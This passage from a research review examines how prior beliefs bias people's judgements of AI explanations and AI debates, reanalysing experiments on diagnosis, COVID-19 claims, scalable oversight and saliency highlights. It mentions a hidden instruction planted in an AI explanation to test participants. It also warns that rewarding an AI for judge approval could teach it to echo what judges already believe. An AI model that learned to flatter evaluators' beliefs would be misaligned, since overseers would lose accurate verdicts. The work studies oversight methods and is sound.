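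Confidence rose by about half a point on a seven-point scale, whether or not GPT-4o's label matched the publisher's leaning. Some of this rise may have come from reading the extract a second time, because no group reread the extracts without seeing the AI's label.

People changed their labels more often after reading a longer explanation (37 of 186 labels) than after a short one (14 of 186). When they had initially disagreed with GPT-4o, they adopted its label in 32 of 76 cases after the longer explanation and 10 of 68 after the short one. GPT-4o had produced the two versions separately and given different labels to 8 of the 60 articles, but excluding those articles hardly changed the result. Nobody saw GPT-4o's label without an explanation, so the study didn't measure how often people would have changed their labels in response to its label alone.

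Political leaning did not significantly predict people's first labels or how often their final labels matched the publishers' leanings (r = −.09, p = .081). This is weak evidence against belief bias, because neither analysis tests whether people prefer AI labels that suit their politics. The analysis of switching included political leaning as a predictor but did not test whether its effect depended on the label GPT-4o had given. If Democrats accepted "right" more readily for some articles, and Republicans accepted "left" more readily, the two effects could cancel out. The sample also contained only 21 Republicans. The study mostly tests people's general readiness to accept an AI's judgement.

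*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) used questions with known answers. The study analysed data from 283 people, who each predicted whether 15 university students would graduate or drop out. After a first choice, participants saw a prediction from an AI that was right in 11 of the 15 cases, and then made a final choice. Some saw no explanation, and the rest saw the importance of each feature as highlights, a bar chart or a written description. The descriptions put feature-attribution scores into words, so the experiment is more informative about prose as a format than about language models.

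When the AI disagreed with their first choice, people switched 42.9% of the time. They switched 48% of the time when the AI was right and 34% when it was wrong. Their accuracy rose from 65.5% to 72.3%, slightly below the 73% they would have scored by copying the AI every time.

Written descriptions were very persuasive for people with no experience of AI. Their odds of switching were 6.5 times as high as with no explanation, although the 95% interval runs from 2 to 22. With these descriptions, they switched 76.7% of the time when the AI was right and 73.3% when it was wrong, so the text hardly helped them tell when the AI was right. For people with experience of AI, the odds implied by the same statistical model were only about 1.8 times as high. Spillner and colleagues tested the written descriptions and bar charts in a second round of the study, after replacing the scripted AI of the first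 round with a trained model, so some of the apparent effect of the text could come from other differences between the rounds.

People spent about half as long on their final choice when the AI agreed with them. In one explanation, Spillner and colleagues also hid an instruction to choose the option that the AI had not suggested. Of the participants who saw it, 87% did not follow it. The AI had agreed with all of them on that question, which was the easiest in the set. Some may have read the instruction and ignored it, but the result fits the selective scrutiny account of belief bias, in which people examine an argument less closely when they accept its conclusion.

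This part of the study is the most relevant to belief bias, but people and the AI probably agreed more often on easy cases, which take less time anyway. Participants also never judged the explanations, so we cannot tell from the study whether agreement made an explanation seem better.

### Making the AI agree or disagree at random

Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Difference?*, avoided the problem of easy cases by deciding at random whether the AI would agree. Their 81 participants each read eight short descriptions of a patient's symptoms, chose one of three diagnoses and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. They then heard an AI voice recommend a diagnosis and give two or three sentences of reasons. The voice confirmed the participant's choice in four cases and contradicted it in the other four. The researchers wrote the explanations themselves and did not score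 any diagnosis as correct.

| Outcome | AI agreed | AI disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Participants changed their diagnosis | 1.2% | 45.7% |
| Average change in confidence | +0.96 | −0.09 |
| Average time to final choice | 2.7 seconds | 6.0 seconds |

Röthlingshöfer and colleagues acknowledge that deference to the AI could explain the changes in diagnosis, because a person who always follows the AI would change their diagnosis only when it disagrees. They base their case for confirmation bias mainly on confidence, which rose a lot after agreement and barely fell after disagreement.

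An unbiased person could show the same pattern. Suppose someone is 60% sure of one diagnosis and gives each of the other two a 20% chance. They think the AI is right 70% of the time and equally likely to give either wrong diagnosis. If the AI agrees with them, their confidence should rise to 88% by Bayes' theorem. If it recommends another diagnosis, they should switch to that one and be 54% sure of it. Confidence in the final choice rises by 28 percentage points after agreement and falls by only six after disagreement, although the person has given the AI the same weight both times.

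People who kept their diagnosis after the AI contradicted them provide better evidence of bias. Their confidence fell by 0.36 points, compared with a rise of 0.96 points after agreement. An unbiased person who was 80% sure at first should go up to 95% after agreement and down to 59% after disagreement, so the fall should be larger than the rise. Some of the difference could still come from selection. People who gave the AI little weight were more likely to keep their diagnosis and had less reason to lower their confidence, while the average after agreement covers nearly everyone, including people who gave the AI a lot of weight.

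The researchers mainly wanted to test whether a human-like voice would strengthen the effect of agreement, and they found no sign that it did. Participants rated the human-like voice as warmer, more natural and more trustworthy than the machine-like one, but not as more competent. The effect of agreement on confidence differed between the voices by only 0.05 points, with a 95% interval from −0.33 to 0.24, which makes a large difference unlikely. The result for changes of diagnosis is much less certain, because participants so rarely changed their diagnosis when the AI agreed.

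This experiment comes closer to a test of belief bias than the studies of news labels and student outcomes, because the researchers controlled whether the AI agreed with people's first opinion. But it measured what people concluded about the patient, and they could reasonably use their first opinion for that. Nobody rated how well the reasons supported the diagnosis, and the researchers did not deliberately vary the quality of the reasons. The results therefore cannot show whether people find the same reasoning more convincing when they already agree with its conclusion, or whether agreement makes them worse at noticing bad reasoning.

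## Experiments in which people with known prior beliefs judge AI debates

In an AI debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers to a question and a judge decides which answer is right. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the format in *AI Safety via Debate* (2018) as a way for people to supervise systems that know more than they do. They hoped that lying convincingly would be harder than exposing a lie, so judges could identify the right answer even when they could not have found it themselves. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one AI system argues for an answer that is right about half the time.

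Developers could use judges' verdicts to check an AI system, or to train it by rewarding it whenever a judge accepts its answer. If judges tend to accept what they already believe, this training will teach the AI to give answers they already believe. Prior beliefs can also make a debate format look better than it is. If each question has two possible answers, and judges know the answers to 60% of the questions and guess the rest, they will be right about 80% of the time without reading the debates.

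### COVID-19 claims

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested debate on 121 COVID-19 claims that experts had checked against scientific papers. From 650 candidates, they selected 34 people with mainstream beliefs about the disease and 34 with sceptical ones. In each session, a participant first judged a claim true or false and rated their confidence. Then either two copies of GPT-4o argued opposite sides for three rounds, or one copy argued for an assigned side. The AI cited sources, and participants could question it before giving a final answer. The analysis covered 448 debate sessions and 448 single-AI sessions, and the table gives the percentage of correct answers.

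| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 56.0% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |

Debate raised accuracy by about seven points in both groups. The abstract instead reports the gap between accuracy after debate and accuracy after consultancy, which was 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 for sceptical ones. The gap for sceptical judges was not statistically significant (p = .2), and 2.7 of the 4.7 points were already there before the AI said anything. Consultancy made mainstream judges less accurate, which accounts for about half of their gap.

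Mainstream judges seem to have done badly in consultancy because they trusted the AI more. By the published counts, they ended up with the consultant's answer in about 78% of sessions, compared with 67% for sceptical judges. When the consultant argued for a wrong answer and the judge had started with the right one, mainstream judges switched to the wrong answer 60% of the time and sceptical judges 39%. This difference may have more to do with a general willingness to trust AI than with beliefs about COVID-19. Debate's advantage may also not differ between the groups. In a model that allowed for repeated judgements by the same person, the 95% interval for the odds ratio comparing them ran from 0.87 to 2.74, which includes 1, the value for no difference.

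The consultancy sessions resemble the two-by-two design of the syllogism experiments, because the consultant could be right or wrong and the judge could already agree or disagree. Rahman and colleagues report accuracy in each case, from which one can calculate how often judges accepted the consultant's answer:

| Consultant's answer | Judge already agreed | Judge disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 90% | 75% |
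| Wrong | 81% | 51% |

On average, judges accepted an answer 23 percentage points more often when they already agreed with it, and 16 points more often when it was right. The signal detection criterion, c, was about −1.1 when judges already agreed and −0.3 when they disagreed, and sensitivity, d′, was about 0.4 and 0.6 respectively. Judges were much readier to accept answers they agreed with, and perhaps a little worse at noticing when those answers were wrong. Favoring those answers isn't necessarily an error, since the judges' first answers were right 61% of the time and deserved some weight. The columns also contain different claims, since people are more likely to start out wrong on misleading ones.

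Debate corrected confident judges less often than unsure ones. Among judges who started with the wrong answer, 62% switched to the right one if their initial confidence was below about 40 out of 100, compared with 33% if it was above about 70. It is unclear how much of the overall gain came from the arguments, because the debaters quoted evidence that participants had not seen, and no group read that evidence without the debate.

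### Unfamiliar discoveries

Sorting people by their general beliefs about COVID-19 revealed little about how they would answer specific questions, since both groups were almost equally accurate at the start. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) uses questions on which a false general belief would lead people to the wrong answer. They cover ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about. For example, someone who thinks that nobody has built a reliable supersonic aircraft will probably doubt that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. The wrong answer is that the country only funded research and then gave up.

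Participants stated their general belief, answered a specific question and rated their confidence. They then read a three-round debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and answered again. The debaters wrote each round simultaneously, because Carro, Mester and colleagues had found in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) that an AI judge favoured the second speaker when debaters took turns. Each participant judged only one debate, so earlier debates could not influence their judgment. The researchers wanted about half of the participants to hold the false general belief. When one group was too large, they removed some of its responses at random.

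The study included 507 people, but they were spread over five experiments. The main comparison of debate with consultancy involved 172 of them.

| Format and general belief | People | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate, true belief | 47 | 61.7% | 70.2% |
| Debate, false belief | 45 | 20.0% | 44.4% |
| Debate, all | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Consultancy, true belief | 48 | 60.4% | 58.3% |
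| Consultancy, false belief | 32 | 37.5% | 34.4% |
| Consultancy, all | 80 | 51.25% | 48.75% |

After debate, 19 people changed from the wrong answer to the right one and four changed from right to wrong (p = .028 after correction for multiple tests). Consultancy did not improve accuracy, but it raised average confidence from 57 to 73 out of 100.

The 16-point gain probably overstates the effect of debate, because the group started below the 50% expected from guessing. An unusually low first score tends to be followed by one closer to the average (regression to the mean). If everyone in the debate group had chosen their second answer by tossing a coin, accuracy would still have risen to about 50%, which would account for more than half of the observed gain. The final score, 53 right out of 92, is not clearly better than guessing. The consultancy group also started ten points higher, so comparing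 changes in accuracy favours debate. Final accuracy differed by only nine points, with a 95% interval of roughly −6 to 24.

Data from two of the other experiments strengthen the case for debate. In those experiments, another 232 people read a debate and answered again before discussing the question with other people or with two AI systems. Together with the original 92, they rose from 48.5% to 58.6%, a gain of ten points with a 95% interval of about 5 to 16. Regression to the mean cannot explain this, because the combined group started close to 50%.

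Carro and colleagues emphasise that debate most helped people with false general beliefs, although they call the group differences descriptive and note that these people had more room to improve. The combined data suggest a different interpretation. The table, calculated from the published percentages, shows how many people changed their answer after reading the debate.

| General belief | Started right and changed | Started wrong and changed |
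|---|---|---|
| True | 14 of 117 (12%) | 24 of 64 (38%) |
| False | 11 of 40 (28%) | 34 of 103 (33%) |

People with true general beliefs were three times as likely to give up a wrong answer as a right one. Those with false general beliefs were almost equally likely to give up a right or a wrong answer. Their accuracy still rose from 28% to 44% because most of them started with a wrong answer. Debate may therefore have made these people less sure without helping them tell which side was right. However, only 40 of them started with the right answer, so a real benefit could easily have gone undetected.

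Majority votes did not solve this problem. The researchers combined the answers of people who had read the same debate into groups of three, and the groups' accuracy rose from 43.1% to 62.5%. Groups in which most members held the true general belief reached 83.3%, but those in which most held the false one reached 41.7%. Discussion did not improve accuracy, but people became more confident.

In another experiment, 89 people read a debate about one question and then answered a different question on the same topic. Accuracy was 50.56% on the initial question and 58.43% on the later one. Carro and colleagues conclude that the benefit of debate transfers to related questions, partly because accuracy on the later question was almost the same as when people answered the question under debate. But the interval for that difference runs from −15 to +13 points, and the 95% interval for accuracy on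 the later question runs from 49% to 67%, so there may have been no transfer or a lot. The test of whether accuracy on the later question exceeded chance gave p = 1.0 after correction. This doesn't show that transfer failed, because correcting for many tests can raise even a fairly low p-value to the maximum of 1.

### AI judges with assigned beliefs

Human judges are slow and expensive, so researchers also test whether AI systems can replace them. Rahman and colleagues gave GPT-4o profiles that matched their participants' age, education, politics and COVID-19 beliefs. After debate, GPT-4o with a profile was right 78.5% of the time when the debaters knew the profile and 77.3% when they did not. The corresponding accuracy was 70.1% for people and 69.8% for GPT-4o without a profile.

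The profiles did not make GPT-4o judge much like the people it was imitating. It gave the same verdict as the human participant after 66.1% of debates with a profile and 67.9% without one. Two judges who are right 70.1% and 78.5% of the time would agree on 61% of claims even if their mistakes were unrelated. GPT-4o may already have known many of the answers, so its higher final accuracy is not evidence that debate helps it more than it helps people.

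Carro and colleagues measured what AI judges knew beforehand and found that debate had mixed effects. Without assigned beliefs, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4% after debate, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, which just missed statistical significance. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. A judge that is already right about 85% of the time has less room to improve after a debate than to get worse.

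The researchers created AI judges with false beliefs by describing the beliefs in the instructions. Claude Sonnet 4 became more entrenched after debate. Its accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4% with a true general belief and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% with a false one, although neither change was individually significant. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy with false beliefs rose from 3.5% to 20.2%. These results are probably weak evidence about belief. The researchers told the models to answer from the assigned point of view but to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons, so the differences may reflect how each model balanced the two instructions.

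### Judges who know which answer the AI prefers

In the experiments on COVID-19 and unfamiliar discoveries, researchers assigned the AI systems their sides. Someone checking a real AI system will often know which answer it gave and expect that answer to be right. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias: A challenge for scalable oversight*, studied this kind of prior belief about the system's competence.

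Their first study gave 192 people four questions each, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. GPT-3.5 had answered three of each person's four questions correctly. Participants knew that it was usually but not always right. They answered each question, chatted with the model and answered again. Before the chat, half also read two arguments by the model, one for each possible answer.

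Accuracy rose from about 55% to 71%, but people would have scored 75% by copying the model's original answers. Reading both arguments did not significantly improve overall accuracy. Participants who read both moved less towards the model's answer and were more accurate than the others on the questions it had got wrong. Recchia and colleagues found this advantage in an exploratory analysis, so it needs replication. Similarly, on exam problems, people accepted fewer wrong answers with two-sided explanations than with one-sided ones. But greater doubt made the participants' final probabilities less accurate overall when the model was usually right.

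In 72 cases, participants gave the right answer although the model's original answer had been wrong. The researchers read these conversations and found that in 20 of them the model had argued for the right answer this time. In another 40, participants had caught the model contradicting itself, pieced together the answer from its replies, or both. Questioning can therefore expose errors, but it would work less well against a model whose mistakes are consistent.

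The second study gave people much more time. It recruited 106 freelancers, who each answered 48 questions over several weeks and spent about 20 minutes researching each one online. Before researching each question, they read GPT-4's answer and its reasons. The answers were right 75% of the time. Half of the freelancers also received a list, written by GPT-4, of things to check. The list did not help, and both groups scored about 73% to 74%. Ten people who did the research without AI help scored 73% on average, though their scores varied widely.

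Online research made participants more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, suggesting that people may have trusted a conclusion more when they found support for any of the claims leading to it. If so, extra checking would make some errors harder to correct. But GPT-4 learned from internet text, so the questions it got wrong may be ones on which online sources are misleading or hard to understand. In that case, even an unbiased participant could have become more confident in a wrong answer. The ten people who worked without AI help researched the same questions, so their accuracy on the ones GPT-4 got wrong would help distinguish the two explanations, though such a small group would give only a rough answer.

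### Payment for accuracy

González and colleagues recommended paying participants for accuracy, but these two studies are sometimes only superficially relevant to that advice. In the first, half of the participants knew they would earn a £6 bonus if GPT-3.5 became at least ten points more accurate by imitating their way of questioning it. The bonus did not reward correct answers. Nobody earned it, and knowing about it had no significant effect on accuracy or on how far people moved towards the model's answer.

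The second study did pay for correct answers, but only for the last 39 participants, who received an extra $15 for each one. In the group without GPT-4's list, accuracy was 74% both with and without this bonus. In the group with the list, it was 75% with the bonus and 72% without. The researchers did not assign the bonus at random, and they changed the instructions at the same time, so the three-point difference could have other causes. Participants offered the bonus still became more confident in wrong answers after their research. Payment may discourage careless answers, but it can't be expected to correct a sincerely held belief.

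### Knowledge that the model lacks

Bowman and colleagues reported in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) that people chatting with a language model answered difficult questions better than either people or the model alone, and suggested that careful questioning had helped. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that, on questions of factual knowledge, people were less likely to be right if the conversation went beyond one turn. The same pattern appeared in a replication.

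They suggest that participants may have answered when they knew the answer and otherwise copied the model. If a person knows a share k of the answers, and the model is right on a share m of the rest, this strategy gives:

Accuracy = k + (1 − k)m

Suppose the person knows 20% of the answers and the model is right 75% of the time, both on the questions the person can answer and on the rest. Together they score 80%, five points above the model, without anyone evaluating an argument. If the model is right 95% of the time, they score 96%, only one point above it. The reanalysis shows why a result with one model may not hold for a better one, but it doesn't prove that people used this strategy, since harder questions may have made the conversations longer.

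### Comparing the controls

In all three studies, people gave their own answers first. This shows what judges already knew and which of them changed their minds. But people may stick to an answer because they have already given it or, as with Hase and Bansal's two rounds, may improve just from seeing the question twice. A separate no-debate baseline avoids both problems because some judges answer only with a debate and others only without one. Kenton and colleagues used such a baseline in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024). This design cannot show which judges changed their minds, however, and the groups may differ by chance. In the main comparison by Carro and colleagues, the groups differed by ten points before the AI had argued for anything.

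Choosing unfamiliar topics makes judges less likely to know the answer, but it also excludes strong convictions. Participants who read about supersonic aircraft or mirror-image molecules had an average initial confidence of 58 out of 100, so their results may not apply to people with firm beliefs about vaccines. The COVID-19 study is more informative about such people, but it included judges who already knew many of the answers.

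Balancing belief groups ensures that enough people start with a false belief for researchers to see whether a debate corrects or misleads them. Balancing doesn't remove the influence of belief, and the average accuracy applies only to an evenly split population. In the combined data from the experiments on unfamiliar discoveries, judges with true general beliefs were right 70% of the time after debate, and those with false ones 44%. The average would be 57% if half of the judges held the false belief and 68% if only a tenth did.

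Balancing people's general beliefs also did not balance their initial answers, so the debate group could start at 41% accuracy. For each question, researchers could instead select equal numbers of people who start with the right answer and the wrong answer. Accuracy would then start at exactly 50% and, on average, stay there if the debate only made people guess again. People with some knowledge might still correct themselves on a second attempt, so the experiment would also need a group that answers twice without reading a debate.

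## Statistical adjustment for measured beliefs

When researchers can't choose their questions to control for belief, they can ask people what they believe before showing them an explanation, and then include the answers in the statistical analysis. For example, a hospital comparing explanations of its own diagnostic model has to use its own cases and doctors, and the doctors already have opinions about many of those cases.

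### How adjustment can change a ranking

Suppose people rate explanations from two methods, A and B, and their ratings follow a simple rule:

Rating = 3 + 1.5 (if the model's answer agrees with the rater's belief) + 0.3 (if the explanation comes from method B)

Method B is slightly better, but raters' agreement with the answer affects their ratings five times as much as the choice of method does. Suppose raters agree with 70% of the answers that method A explains and 40% of those that method B explains.

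| Method | Rating when raters agree | Rating when raters disagree | Share of answers raters agree with | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.5 | 3.0 | 70% | 4.05 |
| B | 4.8 | 3.3 | 40% | 3.90 |

A researcher who looked only at the overall averages would choose A, even though B does better both when raters agree with the answer and when they don't. This is an example of Simpson's paradox. B's overall lead is its real advantage plus the effect of unequal agreement:

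0.3 + 1.5 × (0.40 − 0.70) = −0.15

Adjustment removes the second part by comparing the methods at the same level of agreement, where B leads by 0.3.

Agreement can differ this much between methods if researchers test the methods on different cases, or if two language models explain their own answers and one is right more often. Adjustment is useful even when both methods explain the same answers to similar people, because it removes variation in ratings unrelated to the methods. If raters agree with half the answers, and ratings are independent and have a standard deviation of 1 apart from the effect of agreement, adjusting for agreement gives the same precision with about 36% fewer ratings.

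### A mixed-effects model

Ratings are rarely independent, because each person rates several explanations and several people rate each item. A mixed-effects model allows for both:

Rating = β₀ + β₁B + β₂G + β₃(B × G) + participant + item + error

B is 1 for method B and 0 for method A. G is 1 if the answer agrees with what the rater believed beforehand and 0 if it does not.

| Coefficient | Meaning | Value in the example |
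|---|---|---|
| β₀ | Average rating of method A when raters disagree with the answer | 3 |
| β₁ | B's lead over A when raters disagree | 0.3 |
| β₂ | How much agreement raises ratings of A | 1.5 |
| β₃ | How much more agreement raises ratings of B than of A | 0 |

β₂ measures belief bias only if the explanations are equally good whether or not people agree with the answers. People agree more often with right answers, and a model may explain its right answers better. Including a term for whether the answer is right would help to separate the two.

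If β₃ is not zero, B's lead depends on whether raters agree with the model's answer. With a β₃ of −0.5, for example, B would lead by 0.3 when raters disagreed and trail by 0.2 when they agreed. Its average lead would be 0.3 − 0.5p, where p is the share of answers that raters agree with, so A would be ahead whenever p was above 60%. Because there is no single adjusted ranking, researchers have to say how often they expect real users to agree with the model.

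The participant term accounts for some people giving higher ratings than others, and the item term accounts for some items receiving higher ratings than others. Without the participant term, the analysis would treat 20 ratings from one person as if they came from 20 people. The model can also include random slopes, which let the effect of method or belief vary from person to person. Deans-Browne and colleagues started with many random slopes in their 2024 study of political arguments, but each person had rated only eight arguments, so they had to simplify the model until the data could support it. The final version let the effect of argument type vary between people, but not the effect of belief. If people differ in how much belief affects them, the published interval for that effect may be too narrow.

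The formula also gives agreement the same effect on every item. *A New Method for Re-Analyzing Evaluation Bias* instead describes a model that estimates a separate effect of people's attitudes for each of six arguments, three for a position and three against it.

### When agreement is part of a method's effect

In the worked example, raters agreed or disagreed with the model's answer, which existed before either method explained it. Adjustment is riskier for beliefs about evidence. A method chooses which words to highlight, so it partly determines whether the highlights match what the rater expects:

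Method → highlights match the rater's beliefs → rating

Method → everything else about the explanation → rating

Suppose the 70% and 40% in the example were how often each method's highlights matched raters' beliefs about which words mattered. Part of method A's rating would then come from highlighting the words people expect. Its overall lead of 0.15 would still be a real difference in how much people like the two methods, and a company that wanted popular explanations should choose A. The adjusted result, a lead of 0.3 for B, estimates which method people would prefer if both matched their expectations equally often, which would happen only if someone changed one of the methods.

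The adjusted result does not measure faithfulness either. If a film-review model relies on the word "funny", a faithful method will highlight it, and most raters will have expected that. Adjusting for the match between the explanation and the raters' expectations then lowers the method's score, even though its explanation is accurate.

Adjustment can even create a false difference between methods. Suppose half of 100 reviews are easy to understand, and people rate any explanation of an easy review one point higher. Neither the method nor the match with beliefs affects ratings. Method A's highlights match people's beliefs on all 100 reviews, and method B's match only on the 50 easy ones. Both methods have the same average rating across all 100 reviews. But if researchers compare only the explanations that match beliefs, B appears half a point better, because all of its reviews are easy and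 only half of A's are. An item term would correct this if the same reviews were easy for everyone, but not if ease depended on the rater, for example on whether they knew the film.

It is therefore safer to define agreement by comparing the rater's earlier answer with the model's answer, as long as the explanation method cannot change the model's answer. Highlighting methods applied after the model has answered meet this condition. A language model that writes out its reasoning before answering may not, since the reasoning can change its answer. Researchers who also want to know how much people's beliefs about evidence affect the ratings can report results with and without adjusting for those beliefs, and say which question each result answers.

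### Errors in measuring belief

Adjustment works only as well as the measure of belief. In the worked example, suppose researchers record agreement wrongly 20% of the time, perhaps because people answer carelessly or have no firm opinion. Of the answers recorded as agreeing with the rater's belief, about 90% actually agree for method A, but only 73% for method B. At equal levels of recorded agreement, the two methods' average ratings are then almost identical. The adjustment has removed only a third of the distortion, so B's lead of 0.3 has disappeared.

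Asking several questions about each belief would reduce such errors. The questions should concern the particular answer, since the COVID-19 debates showed that people's general outlook can reveal little about their answers to specific questions. Sorting people into two groups also loses information, because a person who is barely convinced counts the same as one who is certain. *I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, a study of beliefs about violent video games, describes this division as standard in its field. Deans-Browne and colleagues instead kept all seven points of their belief scale. They also checked whether its effect was curved, because if it was, a straight-line model would have adjusted too much for some people and too little for others.

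Measuring belief after people read the explanation would cause a different error, because the explanation may have changed their belief. In the experiments reported in *Logical intuitions or matching heuristics*, people made more favourable belief judgements when an argument was valid or merely resembled a valid one. A persuasive explanation could similarly increase measured agreement, and adjusting for that agreement would remove some of the explanation's effect.

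Asking people about their beliefs beforehand can also influence them, by reminding them of those beliefs or making them want to be consistent. *Combining Order and Consistency Effects in Two-Sided Messages* (2026) reports three experiments with 1,124 people who read information for and against homeopathy. The order of the information affected their final beliefs only when the researchers asked a question about trustworthiness between the two pieces. In the political-argument experiments, by contrast, ratings were similar whether people stated their beliefs first or last. The risk probably depends on the task, and may be greatest in forward prediction.

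Researchers can reduce the risk that asking about beliefs affects the ratings by asking much earlier, as Wolfe and Kurby did by recording students' beliefs in a prescreening. But people may change their minds in the meantime, which brings back measurement error. Researchers can also ask only a random half of the participants beforehand and check whether their ratings differ from the other half's. A third option is to use a separate group's beliefs as a stand-in, but this works poorly when people disagree.

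### Testing whether a ranking has changed

Researchers who want to know whether a control changed the ranking of two methods need to test the interaction between method and condition. Separate tests in each condition are not enough, because the gap between the methods can be statistically significant in one condition and not in the other, even when the true gap is the same in both.

In the forward prediction experiment by González and colleagues, the lead of integrated gradients over gradients on ordinary passages fell by this much when the poor model replaced the accurate one:

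(84 − 79) − (58 − 69) = 5 − (−11) = 16 points

Each of the four groups contained about ten people. The uncertainty depends on how much individual scores varied, which González and colleagues do not report. If the standard deviation within each group was 15 points, the standard error is:

- 15 × √(2/10) = 6.7 points for the gap between the methods with one model
- 15 × √(4/10) = 9.5 points for the change in that gap

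The 95% interval for the change would then run from about −3 to 35 points, so the results would be compatible with gradients being three points better for both models, with no reversal. The interval would exclude zero only if the standard deviation were below about 13 points. Chance alone would produce a standard deviation of 8 to 11 points on a 20-question test, and the actual figure was probably higher, since some people may have worked out the poor model's rule and others not.

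In the model selection experiment, the gap between the methods changed by 39 points. With 12 people per group and the same standard deviation, the interval would be about 22 to 56 points. It would still exclude zero if the standard deviation were twice as large.

For answers that are either right or wrong, the usual model predicts the log-odds of a correct prediction, which is the logarithm of the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong:

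Log-odds = γ₀ + γ₁I + γ₂L + γ₃(I × L) + participant + question

The variable I is 1 for integrated gradients, and L is 1 for the poor model. γ₁ is the lead of integrated gradients over gradients with the accurate model, and γ₂ is the effect of switching to the poor model for people who use gradients. γ₃ is the change in that lead with the poor model. The published averages imply a γ₃ of about −0.81, before allowing for differences between people and questions. Trippas and colleagues recommend this kind of regression, or a similar one, for judgements about syllogisms.

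An interaction can also depend on the scale, as Deans-Browne and Singmann found when two analyses of the same ratings disagreed. A true reversal is less sensitive to the scale, because converting percentages to log-odds can change how far apart two methods are but not which one is ahead. A significant interaction does not prove a reversal by itself, since one method may be ahead in both conditions, but by more in one. To establish a reversal, researchers also need to show that each method is reliably ahead in a different condition.

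*I Am Right, You Are Wrong* meets both requirements. About 660 people rated the quality of two studies, one that found harmful effects of violent video games and one that found none. People who already believed in such effects preferred the first study by 1.50 points, and sceptics preferred the second by 0.79. The interaction and each group's preference were significant.

Estimating an interaction as precisely as the average difference between the methods takes four times as many people, because its standard error is twice as large when the same number of people are spread evenly over four groups. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 16-point interaction, an experiment like the one by González and colleagues would need about 28 people per group if the standard deviation were 15 points, and 49 if it were 20. Showing both methods to each person would require fewer people, because differences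 in general ability would cancel out, but what people learned from one method could affect how they used the other.

The number of items matters too. Deans-Browne and colleagues used arguments on only eight topics, and the 95% interval for the gap between inconsistent arguments and appeals to authority was wide, from 0.13 to 1.20 points. If the gap varied a lot from topic to topic, more participants would have narrowed that interval only a little.

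### Correcting the highlights themselves

Researchers can also use a mixed-effects model to change what people see. *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* tried this in 2022, after finding that features such as word length affected how people read highlights. In the first experiment, 50 crowdworkers each saw 150 short review sentences with words shaded in red, and rated how important one word in each sentence had been to the model. The researchers chose the shading at random, so a word that raters considered important was no more likely to be dark red than any other. This prevents a method from getting its ratings by matching people's beliefs.

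The shading had by far the largest effect on ratings, but words with a strongly positive or negative meaning also received higher ratings than their shading justified. People seem to have based their ratings partly on which words they would have used themselves. One participant gave a red full stop only three out of seven because they were unsure why it would matter.

The researchers then used their statistical model to predict which words people would overrate or underrate, and made the shading lighter or darker to compensate. They tested the result on 60 new people, who each saw 50 sentences with ordinary shading, 50 with corrected shading and 50 with bar charts, this time based on integrated gradients. The corrected shading stopped the ratings from drifting over the course of the experiment, but it replaced the old distortion from word length with a different one just as large. Bar charts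 removed the effect of word length. Most of the other distortions remained.

The experiment provides little evidence on whether such a correction can remove belief bias. Even with ordinary shading, the emotional meaning of words had no significant effect, so there was no clear bias to remove. The researchers expected the influence of belief to vary more between people than the influence of word length does, and suggested estimating a separate correction for each person. Two people would then see different shading for the same score, which could mislead anyone who had learned to read the colours accurately.

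Later work found another distortion that a word-by-word correction would miss. Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023), in *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, repeated the rating task with sentences from Wikipedia and analysed responses from 100 people. They confirmed the effect of word length and found that the shading of one word changed the perceived importance of the next. With random shading, a dark "New" could make "York" seem more important, because the two words form a phrase, while a dark but unrelated neighbour could make a word seem less important. The pattern differed when the shading showed real scores from SHAP. Two methods could therefore give a word the same score but leave people with different impressions of its importance, because they highlighted different words around it.
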